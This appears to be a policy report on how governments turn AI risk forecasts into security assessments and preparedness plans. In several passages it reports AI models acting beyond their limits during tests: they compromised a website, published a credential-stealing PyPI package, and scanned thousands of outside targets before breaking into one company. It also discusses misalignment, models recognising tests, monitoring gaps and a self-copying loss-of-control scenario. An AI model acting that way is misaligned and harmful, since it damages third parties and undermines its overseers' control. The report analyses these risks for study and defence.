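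Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In the exchange with Amodei that Mowshowitz covers, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the new version has no hard commitments left, although it requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A threshold that a company can change is still a useful record of what the company considers dangerous, but a government should not count on the promised precautions when it estimates D.

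### Harm from AI systems themselves

When the possible attacker is the AI system itself, each factor in the chain means something different. Access is what the operators have connected the system to. T is the chance that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The defences are the monitoring and restrictions inside the company.

Anthropic's August report follows a similar structure. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It considers it very unlikely that they have severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to detect, and thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even in that case. It rates the overall risk as low, up from "very low" previously.

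Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

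Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in the process. Their criticism is more persuasive than their reassurance because they found the weaknesses in evidence that Anthropic itself had chosen.

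A verdict that relies on limited capability becomes outdated as capability grows. The review covers models from July. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models by early December had horizons about 2.5 times as long. Nobody knows what horizon a model would need to cause a catastrophe, so this growth doesn't show when the verdict stops holding, but a government should not reuse July's conclusion for a model released in December. Risk ratings have also trended upwards, and in March METR (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible.

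The change could also come with little warning. Anthropic lists as limitations that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In either case, the evidence for the first link in the chain would look reassuring until shortly before that link failed, or even afterwards.

Evidence about the models' tendencies is hard to interpret even after something has gone wrong. Calvin criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that account, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The distinction matters for estimating harm because a misconfiguration gives a system access it should not have had, which engineers can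 correct, while misaligned goals would remain a problem wherever the system ran.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

An analyst can multiply probabilities only for attacks that someone has thought of. The total risk is the sum over every actor and every path to harm, so any path the analyst leaves out counts as zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central weakness of current risk analysis for frontier AI. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophe scenarios, and combine that work with quantitative estimates. This would cover more paths, but there is no way to check whether any are still missing.

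In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors. The paper starts with an attack rather than a capability forecast. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what could have caused it. This one examines specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

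The nine predictions concern how the attack will happen, so they avoid the question of when, which Danzig considered harder. They can also help before any attack, since a company or government can use a prediction about which mistake will matter to decide what to fix. But fixing the mistake may make the prediction fail. Nobody can score the predictions until the first attack happens, and all nine will then be scored on that single event.

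## How security agencies put AI forecasts into their assessments

Agencies rarely publish calculations like those in the epidemic study, so ministers have to work out from an assessment's wording how likely the harm is and how good the evidence is.

### How analysts build a judgement

Analysts start with a question and a period, such as how AI will change cyber attacks on Britain over the next two years. They gather sources and assess how reliable each one is and how close it was to the facts. An intercepted message from a hacking group is direct evidence of what the group is doing. A company's account of its own model may be accurate, but the company has a commercial interest in promoting it. The analysts then write key judgements, the few conclusions a busy reader should take away. A full judgement states how likely the conclusion is to be true and how much confidence the analysts have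 in the evidence.

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a foreign laboratory a 50% chance of building a powerful hacking model within a year, but with low confidence, because one new report could move the estimate to 20% or 80%.

In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) stated both likelihood and confidence when it discussed the unexplained illnesses American officials had reported since 2016. Most of its agencies considered it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, but their confidence varied because they still had gaps in what they knew. They also published their disagreement about the origin of COVID-19. Five bodies thought natural exposure most likely, two favoured a laboratory incident and two could not decide.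 The assessment's section on AI contains no confidence levels or record of dissent.

### The British probability yardstick

British analysts describe likelihood using terms from a table issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across the government.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
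| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Some terms in the British table of probability ranges differ from ordinary usage. "Realistic possibility" sounds like a small chance but means nearly even odds. Events that analysts call "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, so a reader who dismisses the risk has misunderstood the term. The table also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who believes the chance is 38% has to choose between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". American agencies use a different table, in which "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%.

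The lowest probability term, "remote chance", is the least useful for catastrophes. It covers both of the experts' estimates in the epidemic study, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, although one is five times the other. An analyst who wanted a minister to notice the difference would have to give the numbers as well.

### The NCSC's forecast of January 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years. The agency expected AI to improve existing methods of attack, especially by helping attackers write convincing messages that trick people into giving up passwords.

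A table in the assessment rated the uplift for three groups: highly capable states; a middle group of other capable states, firms that sell hacking services to them and organised criminals; and novices. The highest rating, "significant uplift (from low base)", went to novices for tricking people and stealing passwords. Novices got "no uplift" for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network). The scale rises from "minimal" to "moderate", then "uplift", then "significant", so a reader could easily mistake "uplift" for a weaker rating than "moderate uplift". One entry, "realistic possibility of uplift", describes how likely the uplift is, while the others describe its size.

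The NCSC also assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in those two years. It gave AGI as an example of transformative AI and advised keeping the assumption under review. The probability words in its assessment therefore apply only if no breakthrough happens. Suppose an event has a 30% chance without a breakthrough and a 90% chance with one, and the chance of a breakthrough is 10%. The overall chance is then 36% (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%), which is above the range for "unlikely". The assumption probably did little harm, because the two years ended in January 2026, before even Anthropic expected powerful AI. In a forecast for 2027, it would have excluded the event that AI companies were predicting.

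Two cases from 2025 help show how accurate the forecast was. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators about an August 2025 extortion operation that used "an AI tool" against governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

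| Judgement of January 2024 | Likelihood | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Probably right, but AI's share is unknown |
| AI helps novices gain access, which adds to the ransomware threat | Likely | Probably right; extortionists were using AI by August 2025 |
| More sophisticated uses stay with groups that have expertise, resources and good training data | Highly likely | Mixed; the Chinese group had resources but used a commercial model |
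| More advanced uses appear before 2025 | Unlikely | They did not, on the public record |
| From 2025, criminal and commercial markets supply AI-enabled capability | Almost certain | Right, though the Chinese group's tool was a mainstream product |

The top row is hard to score because the NCSC gave no starting figure. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But the number of recorded attacks can also rise because more criminals take up hacking or more victims report it. Unless AI's contribution can be measured separately, the forecast would look right in almost any year when recorded attacks went up.

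The forecast's clearest mistake was its emphasis on training data. The NCSC expected that until 2025 attackers would need high-quality data of their own to use AI effectively, and thought highly capable states might have enough malware to train a model. The Chinese group instead used a product that Anthropic sells to programmers. An agency that followed the forecast's reasoning would have watched for states building up data and training specialised models, and might have missed a group with an ordinary customer account. The NCSC did allow for a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

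### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC dropped the assumption of no breakthrough and warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55% to 75% chance. This is the closest thing to a statement of confidence in the assessment, since neither NCSC forecast attaches confidence levels to its judgements.

The NCSC expected the largest change to come from AI that helps attackers find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. It said the time between when a flaw is announced and when it is first used in an attack had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It also predicted a divide between systems whose defences kept up with AI and a large number that would become more exposed.

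| Judgement of May 2025, for the period to 2027 | Likelihood | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of hacking more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Probably right, but AI's share is unknown |
| More states and other groups gain AI-enabled hacking tools | Highly likely | Right; anyone with a large enough server can run Kimi K3 |
| Attackers get better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain | Probably right; Britain and its allies said in June 2026 that the time to exploitation was shrinking, but gave no figures |
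| Skilled attackers who can adapt or build AI models get better at finding unknown flaws | Highly likely | AI can do this; little public evidence on attackers |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Cannot be scored from public evidence |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | No sign of it; Anthropic restricted its best hacking model to vetted organisations |
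| Attackers develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on the definition |

The forecast has done well so far, but many of its judgements were likely to come true anyway. Five of the six key judgements at the top of the assessment use "almost certainly" at least once. Some of these could hardly fail, such as the judgement that poor security gives attackers more opportunity to misuse AI systems. Five independent judgements would probably all come true if each had a 95% chance, but they would also all come true about 24% of the time if each had only a 75% chance. So even if all five came true, that would be weak evidence of how well the NCSC judges probabilities.

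### The judgement on fully automated attacks

The NCSC judged it "unlikely to 2027", meaning a 25% to 35% chance, that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks". But the next sentence of the assessment, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", gives no probability, so a reader who remembered only that sentence would think the forecast was much firmer than it was.

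The Chinese campaign came close, but Anthropic said that people still made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. Accidents are stronger evidence against the judgement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the three cases behind the dispute over whether a misconfiguration was to blame. In one, Claude compromised a website. In another, Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library of Python code, treating this as part of a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The code took login details from that system and got into more of the company's infrastructure.

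In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The NCSC did not define the terms that determine whether these cases refute the forecast. The models seem to have carried out the attacks from finding a target to breaking in, which is a fair reading of "end-to-end". Anthropic's staff set up the tests but did not choose the real victims. It is more doubtful that the attacks were "advanced", because hackers have planted malicious packages in public libraries for years. The assessment is also about hostile groups, and none were involved in these cases.

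The judgement still holds on the public evidence as a forecast about hostile attackers, and the forecast period ends in less than a month if "to 2027" means the start of that year. It has probably failed as a forecast about what AI can do, but that alone would not make it a bad forecast, because about three in ten of the events that a well-calibrated agency calls "unlikely" should still happen.

The NCSC's forecasts also had no category for accidents like these, in which a company's own model breaks into other people's systems during a test. The forecasts sorted threats by attacker, from capable states down to novices, and rated each group's skill and, in 2024, its intent.

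### The American threat assessments from 2024 to 2026

The law requires American intelligence agencies to publish a joint assessment each year. The table compares the last three, and its 2025 entry is based on Defense One.

| Edition | Treatment of AI | China's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A few paragraphs under "Disruptive Technology", alongside biotechnology | Chinese firms already lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance; the armed forces are researching AI for missile guidance and finding targets |
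| 2025 | Russian deepfakes and Russia's use of AI in war, especially against drones | A national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 |
| 2026 | A section of its own, about a page long | The "most capable competitor", which aims to overtake the United States as global leader by 2030 |

AI has become more prominent in the assessments, but they have not become more specific about the threat it poses. In 2024 the U.S. Intelligence Community mentioned AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons as possible unintended consequences of AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and noted that armed forces had already used it to influence targeting in recent conflicts. But on hacking, it said only that AI has the potential to influence cyber operations. The 2026 assessment's sections on cyber threats and on weapons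 of mass destruction do not mention AI.

The 2026 section on AI also has no probability words, although elsewhere in the same document the agencies use "probably" for drug smugglers' routes and "almost certainly" for adversaries' missile programmes. The 2030 date for China is China's goal, given without an estimate of how likely China is to achieve it.

Each edition concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". A short horizon usually excludes long-range AI forecasts, and it could explain why the agencies did not discuss the arrival of powerful AI in 2024 and 2025. It explains the omission less well in the 2026 edition, which came out in March and so looked ahead primarily to March 2027. Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, within that period. The agencies neither endorsed nor disputed the forecast.

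The agencies look further ahead on other subjects than they do on AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It said the timing of quantum computers was unclear and listed the obstacles. Missiles are easier to project because satellites can observe factories, silos and test flights, while a data centre looks much the same from above whichever model it is training. Still, the agencies could have said that the timing of powerful AI was unclear, as they did for quantum computers, and named the evidence that would change their minds.

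A yearly document also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition used information available up to 14 March. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the time horizons of leading models will grow about tenfold before the next edition appears.

### Criticism of the 2026 edition

*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the assessment understates cyber risk and hedges on specific operations that adversaries already have under way. It praises the general analysis of the cyber landscape and the attention to AI. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* objects that the assessment never names Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, which BISI considers China's most consequential intrusions into American infrastructure, and does not discuss AI in disinformation and election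 interference.

OODA Loop's *Why restraint defines the 2026 threat assessment* defends the agencies, arguing that a public, strategic document does not need to name hacking groups and that treating cyber threats as more urgent than others could distort government spending. The defence is reasonable on the question of names, because they would tell readers little more about the danger. The assessment already calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat and says the country is preparing positions inside American networks for future attacks.

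The defence does not explain why the link between AI and hacking is missing. Gabbard told the Senate about the AI-assisted extortion operation as a sign of what was to come, but the written section on cyber threats does not mention AI. Disinformation, by contrast, may have been left out because policy changed. Defense One points out that officials discussed AI's role in disinformation at length in 2024, and that the Trump administration and its party have since dismantled government efforts against it. The topic's absence is therefore poor evidence that the agencies think the threat has shrunk.

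### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

Three months after the American assessment, cyber security officials gave a much more urgent warning. On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, a close intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). In this three-page statement to business leaders, they wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

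The statement gives no probabilities or confidence levels, names no model and cites no evidence. It also doesn't explain whose expectations the models would exceed, or what would happen within months. The head of the NCSC signed it, although his agency's own assessments use the yardstick for every judgement. This is probably because the statement had a different purpose, since the agencies described it as a call to action. But nobody can score it as a forecast, because the agencies could say they were right if a model does something surprising in 2027, or that companies acted in time if little changes.

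Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the agencies' statement "light on details" and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice. The agencies asked companies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace or isolate unsupported equipment, restrict who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. Most of it would be worth doing even if the timeline were years, so a company can follow the advice without accepting the forecast. The forecast matters more for an expensive choice, such as whether to replace an old control system this year or at the end of its life in 2031.

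### What the agencies knew about Mythos

Reuters linked the warning to officials' growing concern about two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Much more is public about Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Anthropic gave access only to vetted organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

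The American signatories had direct experience of Mythos. The Next Web reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was using it on classified networks, and that parts of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were testing it. The statement may have drawn on classified results that the agencies could not publish. That would explain the lack of evidence in the text, but readers still have to take the timeline on trust.

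Earlier in June, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and the company switched the models off for all customers in response. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those cut off. At least one of the five countries could therefore no longer check the evidence for itself when they issued their joint warning.

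More than 100 cyber security experts and executives objected to the order in a letter to the government. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they are right, Mythos was a smaller advance than the publicity suggested. Their view does not weaken the agencies' timeline, because if several models, including open-source ones, can already do similar work, the access lag is short and hostile groups will probably have the ability sooner.

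### Senator Warner's account

At a hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Economist quoted the remark, and people on social media soon turned it into a story that an AI had hacked the NSA.

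The best source for what happened is Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An American official told the AP that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner's words describe exploitation, which goes a step further than finding vulnerabilities. The official spoke anonymously, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so even this more careful account depends on one person.

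Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, also warned against taking the quotation literally. Straight Arrow quotes him as saying that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and reports him saying that he should have added caveats. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of new models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case.

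An analyst would need several more facts before using the test in an assessment:

- how many systems the testers tried, and how serious the flaws were;
- whether Mythos started from outside the networks or already had an account on them, since classified networks are normally cut off from the internet;
- how long a good human team takes to find the same flaws;
- how much of the work the people running the test did themselves.

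The third is especially important for estimating uplift. Finding such flaws "within hours" is a modest improvement if the NSA's own testers usually find them in a day, but a very large one if they had searched for years and missed them. The public accounts support a narrower conclusion than Warner's: a leading model, used by skilled people with official access, quickly found weaknesses in some of the best-protected networks in the world. That is still good reason to expect trouble for ordinary companies, whose defences are usually much weaker.

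### AI in Britain's risk register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies the country could face. Its standards for likelihood are stricter than those in the intelligence agencies' reports, which helps explain why AI has no entry of its own.

The register separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is an event, such as a flood, a pandemic or an attack on the electricity grid. A chronic risk does its damage gradually and continuously, as climate change does. For each acute risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version that they think could plausibly happen. They score its impact, and then its likelihood over the next two years if someone would have to cause it deliberately, or over five years if not. The likelihood scale has five levels:

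| Level | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

For rare disasters, this scale is much better than the yardstick. A yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 0.6% over two years, which is level 2, while a yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 3%, which is level 3. The fivefold increase, which the yardstick does not show, would move an entry up a level.

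The 2023 edition of the register listed AI as a chronic risk. AI does not fit the acute format well, because it can contribute to many different events. If AI makes a cyber attack on a hospital or a power station more likely, officials can raise the likelihood in the existing entry for that attack. A separate entry for AI could count the same attack twice.

Loss of control of an AI system would be a distinct event and is harder to place elsewhere in the register. But officials would first have to choose a period. The register uses two years for malicious attacks and five for accidents, and an AI system that pursues its own aims is not clearly either. They would then need a probability that colleagues in other departments could defend, and forecasters disagree too much to supply one. Even for epidemics, which are better understood, the middle half of forecasters in the Forecasting Research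 Institute's later survey gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1% for a single year. Over two years that is roughly 0.01% to 2%, which spans levels 1 to 3.

The short periods also lower the score of any danger that most experts expect later. If officials had used the median date of 2050 from the institute's expert panel, a scenario that required AGI would have received a low score for the next five years. Anthropic's date would have put the same scenario well inside that period, so the score would have depended largely on whose forecast officials chose.

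Calling AI a chronic risk avoids that choice, but it also keeps AI off the chart that ranks acute risks by likelihood and impact, because chronic risks have no likelihood score. Ministries and local emergency services use that chart to decide what to prepare for. A sudden disaster caused by AI could therefore be left without a scenario, and without anyone responsible for planning the response. Officials could write such a scenario and prepare for it without agreeing on a probability, but the register's format does not let them enter it without one.

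## How governments plan when the date is uncertain

Officials who cannot agree on when a dangerous capability will arrive still have to decide whether to spend money this year preparing for it. They can often decide without settling on a date, because the best choice may be the same across a wide range of probabilities that the capability will arrive soon.

### When preparation is worth its cost

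Early preparation pays if:

p × L × s > K

Preparation breaks even when p, the probability that the capability arrives before defences would otherwise be ready, equals K ÷ (L × s). K is the cost of the preparation, L is the loss if the capability arrives that early, and s is the share of that loss the preparation would avert.

In an invented example, a country's water companies plan to replace their old control systems by the end of 2036, and the government could pay £200 million to replace them now. Officials see a 50% chance that hostile groups will have AI able to break into the old systems before then. They expect the attacks to cost £5 billion in that case, and think new equipment would avert 40% of the loss. The expected saving is £1 billion (0.5 × £5 billion × 0.4), five times the cost, and replacement would break even at a probability of 10%.

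If the probability is 5% rather than 50%, the expected saving falls to £100 million and the programme is no longer worth its cost. The programme is worth its cost at both 20% and 60%, so a disagreement between forecasters who give those figures doesn't affect the decision. A disagreement between 5% and 15% does affect it, because the programme is worth its cost at 15% but not at 5%.

Preparation also takes time. Suppose new equipment takes three years to put in place and, for simplicity, that all the damage comes soon after the capability arrives. The equipment then helps only if it is ready before the capability arrives.

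| Case | Chance that the work is done in time to help | Expected saving | Worth £200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work finishes at once | 50% | £1 billion | Yes |
| The same, with a tenfold lower probability | 5% | £100 million | No |
| Work takes three years; 20% chance of arrival during the work, 30% afterwards | 30% | £600 million | Yes |
| Work takes three years; 45% chance of arrival during the work, 5% afterwards | 5% | £100 million | No |

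The last case has the most alarming forecast of the four, but slow preparation is a bad investment in that case. Officials who believe the forecast should look for measures they can finish in weeks, such as disconnecting the old systems from the internet.

Waiting for better evidence also has a cost. In the case with a 30% chance, the net gain from starting now is £400 million. Evidence due in a year might be equally likely to raise that chance to 60% or cut it to zero. If officials wait and start only if the chance rises, the expected gain is about £414 million, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the seven years after the work would have finished if it had started now. Even evidence this clear would barely justify a year's delay, and evidence about AI is rarely so clear.

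### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise plans around one date. Defence planners already work this way. They plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and inadequately prepared for, including some in which AGI arrives very soon. Judging a scenario plausible still means estimating its probability, but a rough estimate is enough to decide whether to include it.

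They also want officials to set triggers in advance, meaning observable events that would make them reopen their assumptions. One example is AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. Officials would have to word such a trigger carefully. Anthropic's agents wrote their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a job that would probably have taken people years, so one official could argue that the event has already happened, while another could argue that it hasn't because the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours.

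Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but none of these events alone changed policy much. When a model crosses a threshold, people dispute what the threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. When a trigger in their sense is reached, officials must therefore meet and reconsider, but they remain free to decide what to do. This is realistic, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant government to do nothing.

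Another recommendation is to ask forecasters conditional questions, because a minister can learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether a policy would change it. In an invented example, forecasters see a 40% chance of a Chinese open-weight model reaching a dangerous level of hacking ability by 2028 if Washington keeps its limits on chip exports, and a 55% chance if it lifts them. The limits would then reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, which a minister can weigh against their drawbacks. However, only one of the policies will happen, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other.

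When to act also depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do, take effect before it goes on sale, and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can begin once effects on jobs are visible, but governments need years to build the systems to deliver it. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously, because yearly assessments are too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

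They acknowledge that much of this preparation may come too late if the shortest forecasts are right, and they take that as a reason to hurry. They also conclude, as the water example suggests, that governments should start with whatever they can finish quickly.

### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND has tested how officials might behave once some of the uncertainty is gone. In its Day After AGI exercises, players act as senior American officials, discuss a sudden AI crisis for about two hours and recommend a response to the president. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported in 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of such simulations.

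*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company has passed a performance threshold that it calls AGI and wants direct government support.

All the players had received the same reports, but their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Players who worried most about safety were willing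 to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

The exercises were discussions in which RAND did not assign definitions to players at random, so the definitions may not have caused the players' choices. A player who already favoured confronting China may have adopted the definition that best supported doing so. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would lack in a real crisis. In this scenario, they had no quick way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, or the claim implied by China's 12-month deadline.

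*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, describes a similar split in ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' advice depended largely on whether they considered AI a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or target particular groups. But the capability they ranked highest, better biological surveillance and early warning, would help whichever view is right, and would help against natural outbreaks too.

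Other governments have also held exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a one-day scenario exercise in 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to start work on the most challenging scenarios immediately.

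### Turning scenarios into a list of capabilities

An exercise usually covers one crisis, and a government that prepares for one crisis may face a different one. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that, like COVID-19, could be spread by people without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should stop ranking AI risks by likelihood and instead ask what they would need to be able to do across many different crises. Defence planners have used this approach for decades. "Capability" here means what a government can do rather than the abilities of an AI model.

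The method has four steps:

1. **Choose scenarios for their variety.** The team takes four kinds of threat: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Within each it applies three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the harm is intended, and looks for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations.
2. **List the response capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target, for example containing an AI system that is already in use. The list has 65.
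3. **Rate every capability against every scenario.** Raters decide whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. Another might want only those that would stop a crisis outright.

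Planners can work through a scenario without assigning it a date or a probability. For example, they can imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would have to switch the computers off. The answers are the same whether the event has a 1% or a 30% chance of happening by 2028.

In the first assessment, the team itself rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it says the results are tentative. In most cases it judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios, but were much weaker against loss of control and concentration of power. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules.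 If that result holds in a larger study, a government could begin work on both before deciding how much risk to accept.

The ranking changed when only decisive capabilities were counted. Containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32% of scenarios, the highest share. Mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%; coordination is almost always useful but seldom ends a crisis by itself.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28%. A government that fixed half the gaps might therefore gain very little.

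The method still depends partly on forecasts. When planners count the share of scenarios in which a capability helps, they give every scenario equal weight, so adding more scenarios of one kind would change the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues know this risk from American emergency planning, where 12 of the 15 scenarios once used involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. Mengesha and colleagues also expect the full list of capabilities to cost far more than any government can spend, so a treasury choosing between a cheap capability and an expensive one will still want at least a rough idea of how likely each is to matter.

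### What national security practitioners expect

The people who would use these methods mostly expect AGI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and other specialists between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

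| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems exist? | 63% expect them by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050? | One in four gave at least 10% |
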